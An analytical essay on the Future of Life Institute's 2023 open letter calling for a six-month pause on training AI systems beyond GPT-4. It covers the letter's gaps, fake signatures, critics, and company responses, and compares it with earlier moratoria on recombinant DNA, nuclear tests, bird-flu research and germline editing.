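The best-known call for a coordinated pause had almost none of the mechanisms an agreement needs to hold. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories couldn't arrange that quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium.

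The pause would have let companies keep selling and improving their existing models, and it would not have affected most AI research.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. A system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile create AI regulators, track the most capable systems and the largest pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm, and pay for safety research. The signatories also wanted ways to distinguish AI-generated material from real material.

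The signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand or reliably control. They feared floods of propaganda, job losses and, eventually, the loss of control of civilisation, and they didn't think "unelected tech leaders" should decide whether to take such risks. They also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to get independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories said that this point had arrived.

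### What the letter left open

A laboratory that wanted to comply would have struggled to tell which training runs to stop. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define a model's power. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March, suggested using the total computation in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold, but gave no figure. OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so a rival planning a large run could not have known whether it would use more.

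The letter didn't say who would check that the laboratories had paused. It mentions tracking large pools of computing power, but governments were to set this up during the pause, so the pause would have had to start before anyone could verify it.

It was also unclear when the pause would end. "At least 6 months" suggests a short break, but the signatories also wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Nobody could promise that by September. In the FAQs, the organisers admitted that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". People who wanted a short break and people who wanted an indefinite halt could both find support in the text. That probably helped the organisers collect signatures, but a laboratory would have wanted to know which of the two it was agreeing to.

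As a petition, the letter could reasonably leave out the details of a pause. The organisers hoped that the companies would stop racing and settle those details together. They believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This is the reasoning of the assurance game. A petition can show a developer that many people want a pause, but it gives the developer very little evidence of what its rivals will do. Later that year, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme that supplied much of what was missing, including tests, an auditor and a standard for restarting.

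### Signatures, real and false

The Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Other signatories first saw the text when the Institute asked them to sign it. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Institute approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. The Institute wanted to keep the letter private until a set time, but someone shared it on social media early. According to DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the letter came out on 28 March, six days after the date it carries.

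The leak did a lot of damage because anyone could use the sign-up form and names could appear before they had been checked. False signatories included Altman, Bill Gates, Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist) and Xi Jinping, whose entry misspelled his country's name. Altman's was the most misleading. Gorrell noted in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman appeared to be asking his own company to stop training its next model.

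When Gorrell asked about the names of Altman and Gates, Anthony Aguirre of the Institute replied that it had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then turned up again, along with the rapper Ja Rule's. The Institute stopped displaying new names so that its staff could catch up, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list. In its notice it blamed high demand, but in its FAQs it acknowledged that people had maliciously added false names.

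Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that some of the names shocked them and that they didn't trust any of the list. They were too suspicious about the most prominent signatories, because a Reuters reporter had confirmed that Musk signed, and the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, vouched for Bengio. But a reader who had just seen a fake signature from Altman had no easy way to tell which others were real. The Institute could have avoided most of this by checking each name before publishing it.

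Estimates of how many people signed also vary. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave a total of more than 1,800 on 31 March. On the same day, the Institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* gave a far higher total that week:

| When | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
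| 29 March 2023 | Over 1,100 | Kahn |
| 31 March 2023 | More than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March 2023 | More than 2,000 | DAIR |
| The same week | More than 30,000 | Vice |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | Future of Life Institute |
| Within two months of the letter | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |

The sources most likely differ because some counted the names on display and others counted every signature submitted, checked or not. The Future of Life Institute kept collecting signatures after it stopped displaying them. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the total at more than 30,000 that September, and *FLI Open Letters* now shows 31,810. About 30,000 is therefore the safest figure. Since anyone could sign, the total is weaker evidence of expert opinion than the names of the researchers who signed.

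### Researchers who objected to the citations

The letter opens with the claim that extensive research has shown AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The organisers cited twelve works in support. One was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth researcher described the harms of ever larger language models.

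Bender objected that the harms she had described came from people using language models in ways that concentrated power, reproduced oppression, and damaged the supply of reliable information and the natural environment, not from AI being too powerful. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the Institute's supporters. According to BusinessWorld, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut agreed with some of the letter but not with how it used her work. She had argued that the AI of the time could make climate change and nuclear war more dangerous without reaching human-level intelligence.

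Tegmark answered that citing researchers meant only that they endorsed the sentence citing them, not the rest of the letter. That is a reasonable reply to Mitchell but not to Bender, because she denied that her paper was about the danger described in that sentence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, stood by the letter and told Reuters it was sensible to consider unlikely events that would have devastating consequences.

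The "Stochastic Parrots" team responded to the letter through DAIR on 31 March. They supported some of its recommendations, including labels for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to address worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and concentrated power. Under their proposals, companies would have to disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produced. People already affected by AI, such as gig workers and artists, would have a say. The team also pointed out that a footnote in the letter listed eugenics among the potentially catastrophic technologies that society had paused, although eugenics has done real harm and continues to.

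The organisers replied in the FAQs that they also cared about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against these harms. They saw no need to choose between present and future harms. The letter partly supports this reply, since it mentions propaganda and unemployment and asks for liability and audits. But the proposed pause applied only to models that didn't exist yet. Gebru found it ironic to demand a halt to anything more powerful than GPT-4 while failing to address so many of the concerns about GPT-4.

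The two sides' underlying disagreement was about whether politicians' attention is scarce. The letter may have badly harmed DAIR's causes if worry about extinction crowds out worry about underpaid data workers, but it did no harm if politicians can worry about both at once. Neither side offered evidence on this.

### Too much, too little, or aimed at one company

Other critics thought the letter exaggerated the danger. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the main harm to come from models like GPT-4 making damaging mistakes once people connected them to the internet. He dismissed the idea that AI was about to cause mass unemployment or destroy humanity. He also predicted that the hype would lead companies to restrict access to their models even further, making it harder for others to deal with the models' security flaws.

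Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". He saw AI helping people in education, health care and food. He also thought only governments could enforce a halt, and that it would be awful policy for them to stop technologies they didn't understand. Critics like Ng could accept that AI carried risks and still oppose the pause if they thought the benefits of the next six months were larger.

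The Center for Data Innovation, an industry group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google, warned that an American pause would give China an advantage, according to the ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). The organisers replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. This is a good answer for a six-month pause, but they had asked for at least six months and expected the work to take longer. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark later gave an argument that would also cover a longer pause. He said China had restrained its technology companies more than America had because its government was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it.

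Some of the people most afraid of AI wouldn't sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, signed anyway. Others who worried about extinction refused because they doubted that anyone knew how to write protocols that would make advanced AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and they didn't want to imply otherwise. Another worry was that researchers would spend the six months learning to get more out of the computing power they already had.

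Some people also saw the letter as an attack on OpenAI. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that OpenAI, as the maker of the strongest model, would have to wait while other companies caught up, including many that employed signatories. Musk's signature made this easier to believe, because he had co-founded OpenAI and then broken with it, and his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

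Tegmark found the accusation "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. His reply addresses the suspicion about motives, but a threshold set at GPT-4 would still have hurt OpenAI more than anyone else. The organisers could have asked each laboratory to stop its own next large training run, whatever its size. This would have treated the laboratories more evenly, but it would also have preserved OpenAI's lead, so its rivals would have had reason to complain.

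### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories what they had meant by signing. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, and offered a half-hour interview or a written form. Of the 143 people contacted, 37 (about 26%) replied, and 21 of those gave interviews. Respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads, and the interviewees came from five continents.

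Almost none of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought a pause would be the wrong step. Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter, though they give no number. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

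Some people signed the letter because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted others to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would give cautious companies a justification for slowing down. Alan Winfield, who studies the ethics of robots, hoped regulators would act, since "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Joe Kwon, who researched how to make models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would be happy even if the moratorium failed, as long as the public paid more attention to the risks.

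When the students asked what worried them about AI, most talked about things that were already happening or close at hand:

- convincing falsehoods and political manipulation
- people becoming attached to chatbots
- fraud with cloned voices
- job losses
- badly paid workers who label data and moderate content
- a few companies gaining enormous power

A few did share the letter's central fear. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

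The sample is small, and the paper was written for a university course and has not been peer reviewed. People with mixed feelings may have been more eager to explain themselves, which would make the signatories look more doubtful than they were. The thousands who signed online after reading the news may also have differed from the experts whom the Institute had approached. Still, 37 people are enough to show that signing the letter was poor evidence of what a person believed. Critics who saw the signatories as a doomsday movement were wrong about many of these experts, and so was anyone who cited the number of signatures as the number of people who feared extinction.

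The signatories' low expectations are also a problem for the organisers' theory of how a pause might start. The organisers hoped to make each laboratory confident that its rivals would stop. If even the people who signed the letter didn't expect laboratories to stop, Google had no reason to expect OpenAI to.

### What the companies did

The companies reacted cautiously. Kahn reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not commented by the day after publication. An Anthropic spokesperson said it was helpful that people were debating different ways to make AI safer, but did not commit the company to anything. Vice found that some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed the letter, but nobody from OpenAI had.

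Altman responded to the letter at an MIT event on 13 April. Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of its thrust and said OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it. But he told the audience that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He added that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and said the company was not doing so and "won't for some time". He also complained that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 with safety issues that the letter had left out completely (The Decoder, 2023).

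On 16 May, Altman went further, telling a Senate hearing under oath that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). That period ran to mid-November, while a six-month pause starting on the date of the letter would have ended on 22 September. If Altman's statements were accurate and the plans didn't change, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 at any point during the pause the signatories had asked for.

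OpenAI's wait before starting GPT-5 fell short of the pause the letter asked for. Altman never presented it as a response to the letter, and nobody outside the company checked it. Rivals promised nothing in return, and Google was meanwhile developing Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. There is also no sign that OpenAI would have started GPT-5 sooner without the letter. But Altman's statements suggest that promising a six-month pause might have been less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it seemed at the time. A promise to wait is useful to competitors even if the company meant to wait anyway, because they can plan on it.

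Musk, who signed the letter, had registered a new AI company in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. He announced it as xAI in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Grok was still behind GPT-4 by the company's own account, so Musk didn't break the letter's literal terms, which allowed anyone to train models up to the level of GPT-4. But he was joining a race that he had just asked others to pause. This doesn't prove that he signed in bad faith, because someone who sincerely wants a joint pause may still race when he can't get one. It did give a concrete example to anyone who had suspected that the letter would let OpenAI's competitors catch up.

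No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. The Guardian (2023) reported in September that the letter had failed to halt work on the most ambitious systems, and that Tegmark blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies. In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), he said the companies were "still going full steam ahead".

### What the letter failed to get, and what followed it

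The Future of Life Institute reviewed the results after a year. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. Set against the original requests, his account looks like this:

| What the signatories asked for | The position in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months | No company had paused |
| A government moratorium if companies refused | Aguirre mentions none |
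| Shared safety protocols with outside audits | Aguirre was still asking for them |
| New rules and oversight | The European Parliament had passed the AI Act; President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results; 28 countries had promised to cooperate at a British summit |
| Liability for harm | Little or none when people misused AI systems |
| Public money for safety research | Aguirre was still asking for it |

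He concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". The organisers had first asked companies to stop voluntarily, and governments to step in if they didn't. By the end of the six months, Tegmark was campaigning for an American agency that would have to approve AI systems, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

Tegmark still counted the letter a success. He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause, and that his main goal was to let people discuss slowing down without fear of looking like scaremongers. The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring mostly said the same thing, well before the six months were over, which suggests that this was not an excuse thought up afterwards. The Institute's FAQs had described a pause by the companies as its "central hope", but the organisers may have hoped for a pause without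 expecting one.

Newspapers and broadcasters in several countries covered the letter. It is much harder to show that it changed any policy. Tegmark mentioned the Senate hearings that followed, and one of the witnesses on 16 May, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed the letter. But senators had other reasons to hold a hearing on AI that spring, since ChatGPT was a few months old and immensely popular, and GPT-4 had just come out. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. In his review, Aguirre lists the new laws and summits that came in the same twelve months, but doesn't claim that the letter produced them.

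A few smaller effects are easier to trace. The Institute said in its FAQs that UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had used the letter to press governments to adopt its AI ethics principles faster. In September, *Debate series* introduced invited essays on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to campaign for a pause. The series' organiser thought the letter was unlikely to stop AI development but had drawn substantial attention to slowing it as a way to reduce extinction risk.

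In May 2023, two months after the letter, Altman and other leading figures who had not signed it endorsed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask them to stop anything (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023).

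## What happened to earlier moratoria when someone broke them?

The signatories of the 2023 letter pointed out that society had paused dangerous technologies before. Their examples included human germline modification and gain-of-function research, but both are shaky precedents. A Chinese scientist secretly created gene-edited babies three years after an international summit had called doing so irresponsible. Virologists who paused their riskiest bird flu experiments in 2012 restarted them a year later. Two older halts turned out better. Nobody seems to have broken the 1970s moratorium on gene splicing. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear tests in 1961 but signed a test ban treaty two years later.

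### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join bacterial genes to genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, then put the result into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned him to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg asked other scientists what they thought and postponed putting the genes into *E. coli*. The first pause was therefore unilateral, but Berg had consulted his peers, which is the obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

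By the summer of 1973, a new enzyme had made it much easier to splice DNA from different organisms into what biologists call recombinant DNA. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

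- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or to other viral DNA

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) asked biologists to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this work, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Biologists could tell from the letter which experiments to stop and roughly when the field would review the decision, whereas AI laboratories could not have learned either from the 2023 letter.

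Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium or threatened to punish anyone. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg later said the same. Since nobody was looking for violations, these accounts show only that none came to light. But an academic biologist would have gained little from a secret experiment, because claiming credit for it would have meant revealing it. As Fredrickson explains, scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing their evidence so that others can confirm it.

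About 150 scientists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. On the last morning, the biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and an overwhelming majority agreed. Four or five people then voted against the provisional rules as a whole. They included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter asking for the moratorium.

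The next day, an NIH committee adopted those rules for laboratories with federal funding. Full guidelines, issued in July 1976, matched each type of experiment to a level of protection. The riskiest permitted work required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

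### Why the DNA moratorium held

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, examined this case as a possible model for AI safety. She found that scientists complied mainly because of informal social pressure. The people asking for restraint were leading scientists in the field who were giving up experiments of their own. They kept the list of forbidden experiments short, partly so that others would accept it.

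The NIH helped to enforce the guidelines that followed the moratorium, because it paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. It never had to use this power during the moratorium. Many scientists also feared that politicians would restrict their research if they did not restrain themselves. On the last evening at Asilomar, a law professor alarmed them further by describing how courts might hold them liable for accidents.

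Commercial pressure was low because hardly any companies were involved yet. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that the same approach would work for newer controversies such as stem cell research, because economic self-interest and conflicts over values had become much stronger. Grace's evidence is more encouraging, since private firms apparently followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, even though the guidelines didn't bind them. But following safety rules is much cheaper for a company than stopping work.

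The rules that followed the moratorium had at least one known breach. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. The breach embarrassed the field, but the guidelines survived. The NIH began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978 because the dangers looked smaller than people had feared.

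By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. This makes Asilomar a limited precedent for AI. Biologists gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months, and Grace thinks it is unclear whether they would have stopped a large part of their work if it had looked seriously dangerous. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Doogab Yi quotes one critic of precautions, the Yale scientist Francis Black, who told an earlier meeting in 1973 that they would slow cancer research and that it was worth accepting some risk.

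The moratorium did not settle the argument outside science either. Towns held angry meetings, the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research, and members of Congress drafted bills, though none became law. Critics argue in a fiftieth-anniversary essay, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that scientists who governed themselves secured their freedom in the short run but caused distrust later. Biologists mostly remember the moratorium as a success, and some leaders of the 1974 call cited it when they asked for restraint on gene editing four decades later, as *Trust in Science* notes.

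### Nuclear testing, 1958 to 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world became afraid of the radioactive fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests unilaterally. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an edited collection of declassified documents on the talks, this put Washington under great pressure to follow.

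That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect cheating. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too, with talks on a permanent ban to begin on 31 October. A pause with a known starting date gives everyone a reason to rush beforehand, and all three countries hurried through more tests in September and October.

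The nuclear test moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961. There was no monitoring network, so each country relied on its own instruments and the others' assurances. Those assurances were weak by 1961, because the formal American pledge had expired at the end of 1959 and Eisenhower had promised only to give notice before resuming tests. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

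The talks kept failing over inspections. American negotiators wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, while Soviet negotiators would usually accept three. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet side withdrew even that offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send spies, and walked out in January 1962 after 353 meetings. Khrushchev could not say so at the time, but he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Coe and Vaynman blame this danger of openness for the rarity of arms control.

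The military on both sides wanted to test again. Khrushchev gave in first, during a crisis over Berlin, and resumed Soviet tests on 1 September 1961. Kennedy resumed underground testing two weeks later and atmospheric testing the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### How a collapse led to a treaty

After the Soviet breach, Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that he knew enough about secret preparations never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. The breach had discredited that kind of promise, but in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain still signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

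One explanation is that the new tests made the danger more obvious. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public fear of fallout with finally forcing governments to negotiate. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 probably mattered as much. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Glenn Seaborg, then head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that Kennedy became more devoted to arms control than any president he had known. Both governments also worried about other countries getting the bomb. Kennedy wanted to isolate China, and Khrushchev feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

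None of this solved the dispute over inspections. The gap had narrowed a little by early 1963, when Khrushchev would allow two or three inspections a year and Kennedy might have accepted five or six, but they still couldn't agree. They got a treaty by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors. The United States had suggested such a treaty in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it each time. He changed his mind only in the late spring of 1963. Before the final talks, Kennedy offered to hold off atmospheric testing as long as others did. This moratorium also had no inspectors, but it covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance.

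The breach therefore didn't produce the idea for the treaty, and nobody can say whether it made agreement more likely. Without the missile crisis, the two governments might have gone on testing for years. The treaty was also narrower than the moratorium it replaced. As Burr and Montford point out, it contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine. France and China ignored it and kept testing in the atmosphere. But the treaty greatly reduced fallout, because the countries that had done most of the atmospheric testing stopped.

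The American argument over verifying a nuclear test ban was similar to the one about AI. Critics invented elaborate ways in which the Soviet Union might hide a test. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, replied that an imperfect system would be enough if it discouraged cheating, which is essentially what Gan's model shows for a pause in AI. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that letting every country test freely was a greater risk to the United States than a treaty that someone might evade.

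### Influenza research, 2012 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States used it to make H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. That December, the US government asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports.

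On 20 January 2012, about 40 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research likely to make highly dangerous H5N1 viruses spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of their work, and to give governments time to decide how to regulate it. They said nothing about delaying the two papers, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. Both papers came out in full that year.

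No outsider checked whether the researchers had stopped, but the field was small and its leaders had all signed. The planned 60-day pause lasted a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that careful reviews had taken place. Those reviews had reached different answers on containment. Dutch advisers were satisfied with an enhanced version of the second-highest level, while Canada's public health agency required the highest.

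In January 2013 the researchers declared the moratorium over, saying its aims had been met in some countries and were close to being met in others (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*). Researchers in countries that had not yet set their rules, including the United States, were to wait. Nobody had broken the pause, but it was ended by the people who most wanted to get back to work, and no outside body had to agree that the danger was under control.

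The next halt came from the US government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, one laboratory sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. None of these accidents came from a gain-of-function experiment, but they made assurances about safety harder to believe. In October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily, whoever funded it. The NIH halted about 20 projects and later let some of them continue.

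The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a special review for proposals to create potential pandemic viruses. In early 2019, Science reported that the government had quietly approved two flu projects under this system, one in Kawaoka's laboratory and one in Fouchier's. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

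After the voluntary pause ended, imposing a pause evidently became easier, because a funder can stop work without persuading each scientist. But the American pauses couldn't compel scientists who had other funding. AI has no funder in the NIH's position, because frontier developers rely largely on private investment.

### Human germline editing, 2015 to 2019

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that any resulting child can pass on. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to cut DNA. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington agreed unanimously that it would be irresponsible to create genetically modified children until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. They did not call this a moratorium, and they had no way to enforce it. Scientists could still edit embryos in the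 laboratory.

In November 2018 it emerged that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had gone ahead and created twin girls from edited embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, in the embryos of couples in which the man was HIV-positive. Doctors could already keep the father from infecting the child by washing the sperm, so the babies had no medical need for the edit. The changes he made did not match the natural variant known to protect people from HIV, and his own data suggested that not all of the girls' cells carried the same edits. The consent form described the experiment as an AIDS vaccine project. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that his team had forged ethical approval documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

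The norm against heritable gene editing failed if it was meant to stop everyone. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) summed up the 2015 statement with "a fat lot of good that did" and reported that other groups wanted to use the technology to enhance people. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he hoped to do something similar to what He Jiankui had done, but he did not get permission.

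In March 2019, 18 leading scientists from seven countries responded by calling for firmer restrictions in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues). They proposed that governments forbid the clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then allow it only under agreed conditions. The signatories included Paul Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. According to Yeager, in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*, the NIH, the American academies of science and medicine, and Britain's Royal Society backed the call to prohibit such editing until there was an international framework.

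But the field disagreed about the remedy. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign because she preferred to support the academies' work on international standards, as Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019) notes. Others doubted that a moratorium would have made any difference to He Jiankui. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes a comment from critics, who pointed out that he had worked in secret and against a clear consensus. This is a strong objection to relying on a declaration alone, but a weaker one to a law, because hospital staff and colleagues who might overlook a breach of professional norms have more reason to report a crime.

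On balance, the breach seems to have strengthened the norm. The world never adopted the moratorium, but in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos, and in 2023 the organisers of a third summit said that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. He Jiankui's carelessness probably helped, because almost nobody could defend an experiment with deceptive consent forms, botched edits and no medical purpose. If he had followed every procedure and cured a fatal disease, many people would have concluded that the norm was wrong.

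The breach also brought He Jiankui no lasting advantage. He lost his job and went to prison, and no rival clinic had to copy him to stay in business. By contrast, an AI developer that cheated during a pause might well gain an advantage.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Who held back | What anyone checked | How the halt ended | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists worldwide | Nothing, though results had to be published to be useful | Scientists voted to replace it with rules | NIH rules that lasted |
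| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | US, Soviet Union, Britain | Each side's own instruments; no inspections | The Soviet Union resumed testing | A treaty in 1963, without underground tests |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | About 40 researchers and their teams | Nothing | The researchers declared it over | A US funding pause, 2014–17 |
| Germline editing, from 2015 | Most scientists, under a summit statement | Nothing | He broke it in 2018, but the norm continued | Calls for a moratorium; a criminal law in China |

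Someone broke the restraint in only two of these cases, and in both a stricter one followed within a few years. This is some evidence that one defection doesn't ruin the chances of a later agreement, but it is not strong, because these are famous cases and people tend to forget halts that collapsed and led to nothing. In both cases, a treaty or a criminal court also gave the later restraint more force than the earlier one.

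AI differs from all four in ways that mostly make a breach more harmful. Far more money is at stake. In September 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasted Asilomar with the AI "gold rush" and warned that commercial rivals rarely hold back. Its example was Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for the market ahead of share listings that could raise tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than any biologist gave up by waiting seven months in 1974.

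AI is also developing faster than the institutions that replaced these moratoria did. The treaty came five years after the first nuclear halt, and full guidelines came two years after the DNA letter. AI developers go through several generations of models in two years. The Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961 caught the United States unprepared, but the United States already had a large arsenal, and a few months of extra Soviet tests did not decide the Cold War. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a party that honoured a pause might not get another chance to negotiate.

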